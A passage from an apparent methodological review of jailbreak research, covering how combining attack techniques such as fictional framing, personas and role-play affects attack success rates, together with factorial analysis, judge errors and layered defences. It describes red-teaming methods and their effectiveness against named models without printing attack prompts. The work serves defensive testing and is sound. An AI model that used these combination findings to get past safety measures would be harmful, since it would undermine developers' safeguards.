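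Neither range measures how secure a model is. If every technique, used alone, always worked on a model, no pair could do better than its parts, and the share of successful pairs would be zero. Bugnot and colleagues take the low share as a sign that current models are fairly resilient to naive combinations. But fictional framing alone succeeded almost half the time on GPT-4 Turbo, which should be a developer's first concern.

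The condition also requires no minimum gain. Two of the techniques each scored 0.4% on DeepSeek, or two successes in 520 requests. If a pair of them persisted in 134 prompts, one success would give it an ASR of 0.7%, higher than either technique alone. With so many pairs, chance alone will produce some apparent improvements.

A more serious problem is that the comparison uses different requests for pairs and single techniques. The ASR of a pair covers only the prompts where both techniques persisted, while the ASR of each single technique covers all 520. This can reverse a result. Suppose that 260 requests are simple and 260 are complicated, and that the pair persists only in the simple ones.

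| | Simple requests | Complicated requests | ASR used in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better technique alone | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Pair | 25% | Does not persist | 25% |

The pair lost five points on the simple requests, where a fair comparison is possible, although it appears to add nine overall. This kind of selection bias could just as easily hide a real gain. Bugnot and colleagues warn that it can affect raw ASRs when pairs differ in persistence, but their filter only removes small samples and does not make the requests match. Recalculating each single technique's ASR on the requests where the pair persisted would correct the bias without new attacks.

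Reporting the pair's ASR over all the requests would also help. Suppose that both techniques persist in a quarter of the prompts, and that 40% of those prompts succeed but only 10% of the rest do. The 40% ASR measures what the two techniques do together, while the ASR over all the requests, 17.5%, measures what an attacker gains from chaining them this way.

### Fictional framing did best alone

Whether combining fictional framing with another technique seems to help depends on which of the two the pair is compared with. When fictional framing followed a weaker technique, the pair usually did better than the weaker technique alone but consistently worse than fictional framing alone. Pairs generally did even worse when the fictional framing came first.

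Bugnot and colleagues explain this clearly in their results, but their discussion lists fictional framing among the techniques that showed synergistic gains. One of their tables also marks a gain on all three models for a pair whose second technique is fictional framing. This fits the rest of the paper only if the mark means that the pair did better than the weaker of its two techniques alone.

The results deserve more weight than the discussion here. Based on the results, a developer should first train the model to recognise a harmful request inside a plain story, then check whether the combinations still work. A developer who relied on the discussion might instead start collecting combinations that include fiction as training examples.

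### What the lack of transfer means

No pair improved on all three models. This could be because each model has its own weaknesses, but it could also be chance. If 14% of the 132 pairs improved on each model at random, about 0.4 pairs (132 × 0.14³) would be expected to improve on all three, so finding none is unsurprising.

Each target model may also have received its own rewritten prompts. Persistence is a property of the prompt, yet Bugnot and colleagues report separate persistence counts for each model. If the prompts did differ, some of the disagreement between models may come from the wording.

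The models are also old. Bugnot and colleagues chose them partly because their defences were weak enough to let some simple techniques through. That was reasonable for a study of how techniques interact, but the percentages don't carry over to the systems developers offer now. The study also stops at two steps with no feedback, so an attacker who reads the intermediate prompt and restores a lost technique should do better. The result is good evidence that carelessly combining two techniques often destroys one of them, and moderate evidence that a combined pair rarely beats the better technique alone on these three models.

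### Three chosen techniques on one open model

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about combinations. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, they argue that safety training teaches a model to resist techniques it has encountered one at a time, but that the same techniques succeed when combined in one prompt.

One study combined three techniques to attack gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download: a teaching frame that contrasts good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The requests covered seven categories of harm, with ten requests in each. Researchers used both automated criteria and human evaluation to decide whether a reply was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 14.3% with "individual methods" to 71.4% with the combination.

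The full results are less clear. With the techniques labelled A, B and C in no particular order, they are:

| Techniques in the prompt | Categories with success | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| A and B | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| A and C | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| B and C | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| A, B and C | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The table shows results for only one technique alone. C might have succeeded in five categories by itself, in which case the best results in the table would not require a combination. Testing the paper's central claim, that each technique fails alone and the combination succeeds, requires rows for the other two techniques alone. A row for the plain requests would also help, because success in a category where the model already complied would not be evidence for any technique.

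The percentages may also overstate how often the attacks succeeded. Shida and colleagues define ASR as the share of responses with harmful content, but every figure equals the number of successful categories divided by seven. If one success in ten requests is enough for a category to count, the headline figure of 71%, or five categories, could represent anywhere from 5 to 50 successes in 70 requests, which is 7% to 71%.

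Seven categories are a very small sample. Going from one to five means at best that four categories changed in the attacker's favour and none changed back. If the added techniques had no effect, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Fifty successful requests against ten would be much stronger evidence, though the ten requests in each category are probably similar, so all seventy provide less evidence than seventy unrelated requests would.

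Shida and colleagues explain the effect as overload. Each extra task, they suggest, takes up capacity that the model needs for keeping track of which instructions have priority, so it becomes "too busy to remember the rules". They also describe the ASR as rising with the number of techniques. But adding B to the pair of A and C changed nothing, and the three pairs ranged from two categories to five. On these figures, the choice of techniques matters more than their number. (The model may have a limit on how much overload can achieve, but seven categories are too few to find one.)

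A placebo could test the overload explanation. The tester would replace the self-assessment with a harmless task that is equally demanding, such as counting the words in the answer. If overload is the cause, the prompt should work about as well as before. If the ASR falls, the cause was something specific to self-assessment. In that case, the filter for complicated prompts that Shida and colleagues propose as a first line of defence would target the wrong feature.

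The study supports only the conclusion that, on one model, changing which techniques appeared together greatly affected how many categories failed. It does not establish that the techniques were harmless when used alone. The result justifies a larger test that also runs every technique by itself.

### Arbitrary and selected combinations

Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair of techniques, while Shida and colleagues chose combinations they expected to work. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues ran both kinds of combination on the same then-current models with the same judge, a comparison that can show how much this selection matters.

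The prompt designs drew on a starting pool of 67 techniques. A program combined techniques at random into 1,000 designs, subject to a few rules about which ones can go together. One experienced red-teamer wrote another 500 by hand, using techniques with a good record and leaving out those that seemed unpromising. Both sets were spread about evenly over 23 basic ways of presenting the request, so the expert could not just refine one favourite. A design counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, or cyberattacks.

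| Model | Universal designs among 1,000 random ones | Universal designs among 500 expert ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Selection raised the share of universal designs about 12-fold on Grok 4.5 and 26-fold on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who ran only random combinations on Gemini would have reported that fewer than one in fifty was dangerous, although an experienced person could raise that share to nearly one in two.

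The random designs also show why this happens. Because the program chose techniques independently, Timm and colleagues could compare the designs that contained a given technique with those that did not. They call the difference in ASR the technique's lift. The expert's favourites all had positive lift, while several techniques the expert left out had negligible or negative lift. A random design often includes some of these. However, lift is an average over many combinations, so a technique with zero lift might help in some and hurt in others.

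Random testing still helped show where the models were weak. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five fields, the average success rates of random and expert designs had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). The expert mostly found more attacks that worked in the same weak areas. A developer could therefore use cheap random designs to decide which field needs work, but not to estimate how bad the problem is. The correlation also can't show whether the two sets of designs got past the same defence.

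The biology results suggest that no combination should be assumed to work in general. On Grok 4.5, 385 expert designs were universal in at least one field, but none was universal in biology. When the same designs were tested on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, ten were universal in biology, so the developer's defences had presumably changed. These results fit Bugnot and colleagues' finding that success depends on the model, and show that it can also depend on the subject of the request within one model.

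The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean that no design succeeded reliably, though some may have succeeded occasionally. A design had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field to stay in the test, so one that succeeded on three would have dropped out. The zeros also do not show which layer blocked the attacks. Even so, 500 expert combinations without one reliable success is a strong result against static prompts. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more effective against well-defended systems.

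Timm and colleagues measured how much a technique adds on average, but they did not compare each design with its best technique used alone. Some of the 385 designs may have worked because of one strong technique while the rest contributed little, as with fictional framing in Bugnot and colleagues' study. The evidence that skilled selection beats random selection is therefore much better than the evidence that combining techniques beats using the best one alone.

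Research on repeated random variations of a request has also found that adding a deliberately chosen second technique raises the ASR.

### What people do when they choose for themselves

People who attack models by hand usually mix techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. Most conversations contained more than one technique. No technique appeared alone in more than 51 conversations, while the one most often mixed with others appeared in 331 mixed conversations.

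Mixing techniques was popular, but the figures offer little evidence that it worked better than using one alone. The most effective pair that Giarrusso and colleagues identify succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). One of its two techniques had a success rate of 31.1% across all the mixed attacks that contained it, so this particular pairing brought no visible improvement. Two other techniques, each used alone, succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations (29%) and 12 of 36 (33%).

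These counts are too small to support a ranking, and the students chose their own techniques for nine different tasks. One task had a success rate of 48%, so whichever techniques they used on it will look effective. The conversations also averaged about three messages, so two techniques in one conversation may never have appeared in the same prompt. The study suggests that mixed attacks are realistic, but a controlled comparison would be needed to show that mixing helped.

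### Why the findings differ

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because "the combination worked" has a different meaning in each study. Suppose a plain request succeeds 2% of the time, a weak technique 10%, a strong technique 60%, and the two together 50%. All of these statements are then true:

| Compared with | The combined prompt does |
|---|---|
| The plain request | 48 points better |
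| The weak technique | 40 points better |
| The average of the two techniques | 15 points better |
| The strong technique | 10 points worse |

Bugnot and colleagues would count this as a failure because they require a pair of techniques to beat the stronger of the two. Shida and colleagues compare the combination with only one of its three techniques, so the same result would look like a great success if that technique were the weak one. Timm and colleagues count designs that reach an ASR of 75%, regardless of what the parts achieve. By that standard, a combination can be dangerous even if it does no better than its best part. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it does little to identify the cause. Liu and colleagues' combined attack did beat its strongest technique on GPT-4, but its designers had chosen three techniques that fit together.

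The measured gain from combining techniques also depends on the model being tested. If a single technique already succeeds most of the time, a combination can add little. If the defences stop every attack, as they nearly did on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, techniques may interact strongly inside the model without changing the outcome. Gains should be clearest where a defence only narrowly blocks each technique. Llama3-8B with StruQ may be such a case, since the combined attack did far better there than any single technique.

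Bugnot and colleagues' result suggests that adding techniques doesn't necessarily make a test stronger, since the added technique may disappear or interfere with the others. Timm and colleagues' result suggests that combined attacks are still a concern, because attackers can choose which techniques to combine. If a developer tested only arbitrary pairs and 5% of them succeeded, the useful next step would be to rerun those pairs on new requests, in both orders, and to run each of their techniques alone on the same requests.

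## Measuring how techniques affect one another

A tester can measure how two techniques interact by comparing four attack success rates (ASRs) on the same requests: the rate for the plain requests, the rate for each technique alone, and the rate for the two combined.

### The interaction formula

Call the techniques A and B, and let Y be the ASR of one version of the prompt. The first digit below Y shows whether A is present and the second whether B is:

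- Y₀₀ is the ASR of the plain request
- Y₁₀ is the ASR with A only
- Y₀₁ is the ASR with B only
- Y₁₁ is the ASR with both

The interaction is then

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

Suppose the plain request for a colleague's medical record succeeds 2% of the time, translation raises this to 10%, a persona raises it to 12%, and the two together reach 45%. The interaction is 45 − 10 − 12 + 2 = 25 percentage points. Grouping the terms shows what the number means:

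(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = 33 − 8 = 25.

Translation adds 8 points to the plain request and 33 points to a request that already has the persona, a difference of 25. The persona adds 10 points to the plain request and 35 to a translated one, which is also a difference of 25, so the interaction is a property of the pair rather than of either technique.

An interaction of zero means the two gains add up. A negative interaction means the pair gained less than the sum of the two, but it may still outperform either technique alone. If translation and the persona together had reached only 18%, the interaction would be −2 points, although 18% is more than either achieved alone.

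*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces this arithmetic to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who worked on agricultural field experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Yates halved the difference, so he would have reported 12.5 points here instead of 25. Comparing interactions from two papers therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

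The formula also assumes that both techniques are still present in the combined prompt. If a rewrite removes the translation, Y₁₁ is just another measurement of the persona alone. The formula then gives about −8 points because translation's gain is missing, even if the two techniques would have worked very well together.

### Adding one at a time and removing one at a time

Many testers start from the plain request and add each technique to it separately. This gives results for the plain request (Y₀₀) and for each technique alone (Y₁₀ and Y₀₁), but not for both together (Y₁₁), so the data are consistent with any interaction between the techniques. Fisher, quoted by Walwyn and colleagues, wrote that a series of such experiments gives "no light whatever" on interactions.

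Others start from the full prompt and remove one technique at a time. The drop in ASR when A goes is Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, which measures what A contributes to this particular prompt. It doesn't show what A can do without B. Two invented systems show how far apart the answers can be:

| | Plain | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that fails only if both are present | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
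| System that fails if either is present | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

On the system that needs both techniques, adding them one at a time makes A and B look harmless. Removing them one at a time makes each look worth 60 points. That adds up to 120, twice what the whole prompt achieves. On the system where either technique is enough, adding them one at a time reveals two serious weaknesses, but removing them one at a time shows no effect. A developer who trusted the removal test there might conclude that neither technique matters.

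If a known prompt is causing trouble, removing its techniques one at a time is still the right way to find which single repair would stop it. This test doesn't show which weaknesses an attacker could still exploit with a different prompt.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, faced the same problem with four optional components of a coding agent. They argue that if two components help only when combined, adding or removing one at a time doesn't reveal this. That is slightly too strong for removal, because removing either one would lower the score. But the tester couldn't tell whether that component helped by itself or only in combination with another.

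A factorial design avoids the problem by also testing the combinations. Three techniques give eight versions of the prompt: the plain request, three with a single technique, three with a pair, and the full prompt. A tester who has done both kinds of test has already tested all eight. With four techniques, the two kinds of test cover 10 of the 16 versions and miss all six pairs.

### Three references for synergy

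Whether two techniques show synergy or interference depends on the result expected from combining them. Suppose the plain request never succeeds, technique A succeeds 40% of the time, technique B 30%, and the two together 65%.

| Reference | Calculation | Expected ASR | The pair's 65% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better single result | the larger of *a* and *b* | 40% | 25 points of synergy |
| Independent action | 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 58% | 7 points of synergy |
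| Sum of the gains | *a* + *b* | 70% | 5 points of interference |

Comparing the pair with the better single result, as Bugnot and colleagues did, shows whether an attacker gains anything by combining the techniques. The interaction formula gives zero when the pair's result equals the sum of the gains. Independent action assumes that each technique has a separate chance of getting a request through, so the pair fails only when both would have failed. If the plain request sometimes succeeds, the sum becomes Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, and independent action becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − Y₀₀). Both adjustments avoid counting the plain successes twice.

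Independent action is the most natural of the three for an attack, but its assumption that A and B succeed independently is often false. Requests differ in difficulty, and both techniques may succeed on the easy ones. If B works only on requests where A also works, at least one of them succeeds on 40 requests in 100 rather than 58. A tester who has kept the results for each request can count the requests where at least one technique succeeded. An attacker could reach that number by sending two separate prompts, so it is a sensible baseline for a combined prompt to beat.

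That count can be well above the best single result. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three templates for one published attack succeeded 69% of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model, while the three together covered 88%. The paper also criticizes researchers for often comparing a new attack with just one setting of an older one. This practice also makes a combination look better than it is, because a better version of one of its techniques might have done as well.

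### Ceilings and the choice of scale

An ASR can't exceed 100%, which limits the interactions a tester can observe. If A and B each raise the rate from 5% to 60%, adding both gains to the baseline gives 115%, so the measured interaction must be −15 points or lower, regardless of how the two techniques act on the model.

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran into this ceiling with harmless prompts. They varied the output format, persona and urgency of 164 programming tasks, with three settings for each, and ran all 27 combinations on five OpenAI models. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of the plain tasks, and each factor by itself added 20 to 30 percentage points. If the gains simply added up, even three of 20 points would predict a score of about 120%, so they sensibly left o3-mini out of the interaction analysis.

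One remedy is to measure in log-odds. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a plain request succeeds 1% of the time, each technique alone 10%, and both together 50%. In percentage points, the interaction is 50 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 31, which looks like strong synergy. In odds, each technique alone multiplies the plain request's 1/99 by 11, so with no interaction both together would give 121/99, or an ASR of 55%. The observed 50% is slightly lower, so on the log-odds scale the same results count as slight interference.

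Both results are correct. Percentage points show how many more attacks get through, which is usually what a developer deciding what to repair wants to know. When the rates are close to 0% or 100%, log-odds are better for judging whether one technique changes the strength of the other. However, a rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, and small counts make log-odds unstable. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each count. Readers can calculate either measure if a report gives all four rates.

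### Eight versions of a role-play prompt

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran a full factorial experiment on harmful requests. They divided a role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario that presents the request as part of a situation, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They either included each part as fixed text or left it out, so no rewrite could erase a part they had included.

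They tested the eight combinations on four small open models, using 257 requests from the AdvBench benchmark, 200 from the HarmBench benchmark, and four role-plays. They measured harmful compliance, the share of replies that a judge found to give concrete help towards a harmful goal. The averages give equal weight to every combination of model, benchmark and role-play.

In prompts without a persona, adding the scenario when the suffix was already present raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points. Adding the suffix when the scenario was already present raised it by 53.7 points. The interaction between the two was 35.0 points, with a 95% interval of 32.9 to 37.0.

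The scenario alone must have added 38.4 − 35.0 = 3.4 points, and the suffix alone 53.7 − 35.0 = 18.7. If these effects simply added up, the two together would have gained 22.1 points, but the observed gain was 3.4 + 53.7 = 57.1. A tester who tried each part only on its own would have concluded that the scenario had little effect.

This can be checked against the paper's appendix. Averaged over the four models and two benchmarks, harmful compliance was 13.6% for plain requests and 83.1% for the complete prompt, a difference of 69.5 points. Adding the persona last accounts for 12.4 of those points, which again leaves 57.1.

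For the three models they tested first, Chowdhury and colleagues list every combination:

| Parts in the prompt | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

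On these three models, the interaction between scenario and suffix, without a persona, is 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0 points, close to the figure for all four models. The separate effects of the scenario and the suffix vary more between models. The two sets of averages imply that on the fourth model, Qwen3-14B, the suffix alone added about 37 points and the scenario alone added nothing.

The choice of reference makes little difference to this pair, because its 65.8% is well above all of them: 26.4% for the better single part, about 31% for independent action, 31.8% for the sum of the gains, and about 35% if the gains add up in log-odds. These are rough calculations from averages.

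With the persona present, whether the scenario and the suffix appear to strengthen each other depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The persona alone scores 17.7%, and the full prompt, which adds both techniques, scores 80.2%. That is higher than the better single addition (50.9%) and the rate expected under independent action (about 70%), but lower than the rate expected from adding the two gains in percentage points (83.7%) or in log-odds (about 83%). For all four models, Chowdhury and colleagues report an interaction of −9.2 points with the persona, compared with 35.0 without it.

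The change of −44.2 points between these two numbers is a three-way interaction, which is the amount by which a third technique changes the interaction of the other two. A plausible explanation is that the persona can partly replace either of the other parts. With the persona present, adding just the scenario or just the suffix already brings harmful compliance to about half, which leaves less for the last part to add.

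Jadhav and colleagues use "three-way interaction" more broadly, for the gap between the gain from a three-part prompt and the sum of the gains from each part alone. This gap also includes the interactions of all three pairs. Their largest gap was on GPT-4o-mini, which would have solved 85.4% of tasks if the gains had added up but solved 73.2%. They describe this as degradation, but the model solved 73.8% with the plain prompt, so the combination mainly cancelled the separate gains and hardly made the model worse.

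The measured interaction also depends on the choice of outcome, as the table's refusal column shows. The scenario alone cut refusals by 14 points but raised harmful compliance by only 5.4 points, because many of the additional non-refusals gave no real help. If every non-refusal counted as a success, the interaction between scenario and suffix would be 26.9 points instead of 34.0.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the interaction inside the models. They left the prompt unchanged but shifted the model's internal state just before the answer towards its average for prompts without the scenario. Without a persona, this reduced harmful compliance in all four models, by 13.2 to 71.7 points. With a persona, the effect ranged from a reduction of 68.1 points to almost nothing. So the context changes the effect of an internal edit as well as the effect of the text. The edit is a poor repair,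 though, because without a persona it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

### What else changed between the prompts

An older comparison in the same paper shows why all the versions must differ only in their techniques. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, and from 0% to 10.4% with role-play. But only the plain requests came with a short system message, so for three of the models the drop measures the combined effect of adding role-play and removing that message.

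Gemma accepts no system message, so it received none in either condition. Its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%, which suggests that role-play caused most of the drop in at least one model. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their factorial experiment kept the system-message policy the same across all eight combinations.

Gemma's 52.7% should be treated with caution, because the same model refused 98.8% of plain AdvBench requests in the factorial experiment. The two runs used different numbers of requests and separate replies, but the gap is more likely due to how the replies were judged. The older run searched them for typical phrases, while the factorial run had a language model read them.

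### Uncertain labels

A judge that has the same error rates in every condition distorts an interaction only by scaling it. In the notation introduced earlier, the judge reports a rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. The interaction formula adds two rates and subtracts two, so the constant FPR cancels, leaving the true interaction multiplied by TPR − FPR. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of reply would report a true interaction of 35 points as 28.

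Problems arise when the judge's error rates differ between prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that such differences can change how attacks rank. Suppose a pair has a true ASR of 20% and no interaction. If the judge wrongly flags 30% of the failures under the combined prompt but 10% under the other three, the extra false alarms add 16 points to the measured interaction. Maple and colleagues left an entire attack category out of their results because of a problem of this kind, after finding that the evaluator could not handle that category.

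In Chowdhury and colleagues' factorial experiment, the judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 labels as uncertain. The researchers calculated how much the results could change if all the uncertain labels, and all the labels for replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, were wrong in the least favourable way.

| Result, in percentage points | Reported | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario's gain with the suffix present | +38.4 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
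| Suffix's gain with the scenario present | +53.7 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Their interaction without a persona | +35.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Their interaction with a persona | −9.2 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

Both gains stay positive, but either interaction could have the opposite sign. An interaction is more vulnerable to labeling errors because it depends on four rates, while a gain depends on only two. The narrow interval of 32.9 to 37.0 accounts only for variation in which requests were sampled and assumes every label is correct.

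The bounds are extreme cases. The interaction would fall to −10.2 only if the judge had made nearly all its mistakes in one direction for the combined prompt and in the other for the single parts. A smaller drop is plausible, because 8,001 of the uncertain labels are for harmful compliance, which was most common with the combined prompts. Correcting false positives would therefore probably lower the rate for the combined prompts most. If only the replies in the "neither" category are in doubt, the interaction stays between +11.4 and +51.8. The interaction without a persona is therefore probably positive, but the evidence for a negative interaction with a persona is weak. Having people relabel a random sample of replies from each of the eight combinations would reduce this uncertainty more than running thousands of new requests.

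### Testing only some of the combinations

Each added technique doubles the number of combinations, so testers often run only a planned fraction of them. This saves work, but it mixes together some effects that testing every combination would separate.

Chowdhury and colleagues' table shows the cost. Suppose they had run only four of the eight combinations: each part alone and the full prompt. The average effect of the persona would then seem to be

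(17.7 + 80.2 − 19.3 − 26.4) ÷ 2 = 26.1 points.

In the full table, the persona's average effect is 18.5 points. The fraction overestimates it by 7.6 points because it includes the interaction of scenario and suffix. Statisticians call this aliasing, and no analysis of the fraction's four numbers can separate the two effects. The other four combinations would have underestimated the persona's effect by the same amount, giving 10.9 points.

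A better-chosen fraction can keep interactions between pairs of components from distorting each component's average effect. Ho and colleagues used such a fraction, running 8 of the 16 combinations of their four components, but the interactions between pairs are still mixed with one another. The interaction between retrieval and a final completeness check is aliased with the one between the other two components, so a tester could see that one of these pairs interacts, but not which. Ho and colleagues also ran a ninth combination that the average effects had suggested would be best. This is good practice, although on the easier tasks the ninth combination scored 0.911 against 0.921 for the best of the original eight, a difference well within the noise of three runs each.

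Fractional designs assume that interactions among three or more factors are small. This assumption is often reasonable in a field trial but riskier for an attack, because a filter may block everything unless several techniques are present together. With two or three techniques, the full design needs so few runs that there is little reason to use a fraction. With more, a tester can use a fraction to find promising techniques and then run every combination of the few that remain.

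### How many requests an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect because the errors of four rates add up. Yates's method gives all effects equal precision only because it halves the interaction. The interaction is not halved here, so its standard error is twice that of a technique's average effect. Detecting an interaction of 10 points therefore takes four times as many requests as detecting an average effect of the same size.

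If ASRs are near 50%, where random variation is greatest, and each version of the prompt is tested on different requests, the standard error of the interaction is roughly √(4 × 0.25 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of requests per version.

| Requests per version | Approximate 95% margin for the interaction |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±20 points |
| 400 | ±10 points |
| 1,600 | ±5 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 percentage points, a tester would need about 780 requests per version, or more than 3,000 attempts in total. Many interactions claimed from 50 or 100 requests could therefore be noise.

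Using the same requests for all four versions usually helps, for the same reason as in paired tests of one technique. The tester calculates the interaction for each request from its four outcomes, which gives a whole number between −2 and 2. The tester then averages these numbers and uses their spread to calculate the standard error.

Chowdhury and colleagues worked this way and calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of related requests. Their margin of about two points is narrow partly because every request ran on four models with four role-plays. The average for those models and role-plays is therefore precise, but it is weak evidence about a fifth role-play, since four are a small sample of the ones an attacker could write.

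Averages can also hide interactions between a technique and the type of request. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses, but the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Testing whether a technique really behaves differently in one category requires another interaction calculation, and so a large sample for each category.

### False gains among many pairs

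Suppose a tester checks all 66 unordered pairs of twelve techniques for interactions at the usual 5% significance level. Even if no pair truly interacts, an average of 3.3 pairs will appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95⁶⁶, or 97%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a judge's false positives build up over repeated attempts in the same way. At a false positive rate of 2%, fifty failed attempts on one request will produce at least one apparent success 64% of the time.

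The pair with the highest measured ASR also looks more effective than it is. Suppose all 66 pairs have a true ASR of 20% and the tester tries each on 100 requests. The highest result will probably be around 30%. When the developer reruns that pair on new requests, the rate will fall back to about 20%, and the developer may wrongly attribute the drop to a repair made in the meantime.

Choosing the comparison after seeing the results has the same effect. To show that combining instructions hurt GPT-4o-mini, Jadhav and colleagues compared its best score under one instruction (82.9%) to its worst under three (73.2%). The odds ratio and the two scores imply that 22 tasks changed from solved to unsolved and 6 changed the other way, which gives *p* = 0.004. But this is the largest drop among the 48 possible comparisons between the six single-instruction scores and the eight three-instruction scores.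 When they compared the format instruction alone to the same three-part prompt, they got *p* = 0.076. Neither test measures an interaction, because each uses only two versions of the prompt.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 66 pairs, a result would need *p* < 0.00076, which is strict enough to miss real but modest interactions. A tester can often do better by picking a few pairs with one set of requests and testing them with a separate set, correcting only for those few.

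The second set should contain only requests that the project has not already used. For the work on internal states, Chowdhury and colleagues chose their settings on one group of requests and held back 258 others for the final test. According to their records, at least 230 of those 258 had already appeared in earlier stages of the project, which may have influenced where they looked. They therefore describe the final results as a repeat of fixed settings on another set of requests, not as an independent test.

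## Finding which layer held and which failed

An ASR describes a whole system, but developers repair systems one layer at a time. They need to know which layer stopped an attack, which layers would have missed it, and how much protection would remain if a layer failed.

### What a single result shows

Suppose a user asks the office assistant, in a rarely used language, to email a colleague's medical record to an outside address, and no email leaves the company. Several explanations fit:

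- The input filter rejected the message.
- The model declined.
- The model tried to send the record but had no permission to open the file.
- The model misread the request and did something harmless.

In the first case, masking leaves the model and the permissions untested. If the model misread the request, no defence worked, and the attack might succeed with a better translation.

The tester learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If the email goes out, every layer on the attack's path failed. The input filter passed the message, the model complied, and the limits on tool use allowed both the file access and the email.

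The result doesn't show why the layers failed. The filter may have been unable to process the language, or it may have scored the message just below its threshold. It may also have flagged the message correctly, but a faulty rule later in the system didn't act on the flag. The first fault needs new training data, the second a new threshold, and the third a change to the code. The attack also doesn't test layers outside its path. This record left by email and not in a reply, so the attack provides no evidence about whether the output filter works.

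### Multiplying the miss rates

Developers add layers because they expect one to catch what another misses. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with assumed figures. The model fails to refuse 40% of direct injections, the input filter misses 30%, and the output filter misses 50%. The share that succeeds is

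0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 6%.

Independence means that one layer's miss doesn't change the chance that the next layer misses too. Suppose instead that a fifth of the attacks are in a language that no layer handles well. The miss rates might then be:

| | Attacks in the rare language (20%) | Other attacks (80%) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 27.5% | 40% |
| Input filter | 90% | 15% | 30% |
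| Output filter | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| All three miss | 72.9% | 1.65% | 15.9% |

Each layer has the same average miss rate as before, but 15.9% of attacks now succeed, up from 6%. More than 90% of the successful attacks are in the rare language.

The product rule can also overstate the benefit of a repair. If the developer halves the input filter's miss rate on the other attacks, the filter's average miss rate falls from 30% to 24%, and the product rule predicts an ASR of 4.8%. The real ASR only falls from 15.9% to 15.2%, because the filter still misses just as many attacks in the rare language. With only the three averages from before the repair, a tester can say only that the ASR was between 0% and 30%, the miss rate of the best layer.

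Darapaneni and colleagues list shared language gaps as one way the product rule fails. Another is building two layers from the same family of models, since an input that fools one will often fool the other. They also point out that some layers never receive the attack. An input filter that reads only the user's message can't check an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. In their example, adding this filter lowers the success rate of such attacks only from 80% to 76%.

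### How much real layers overlap

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

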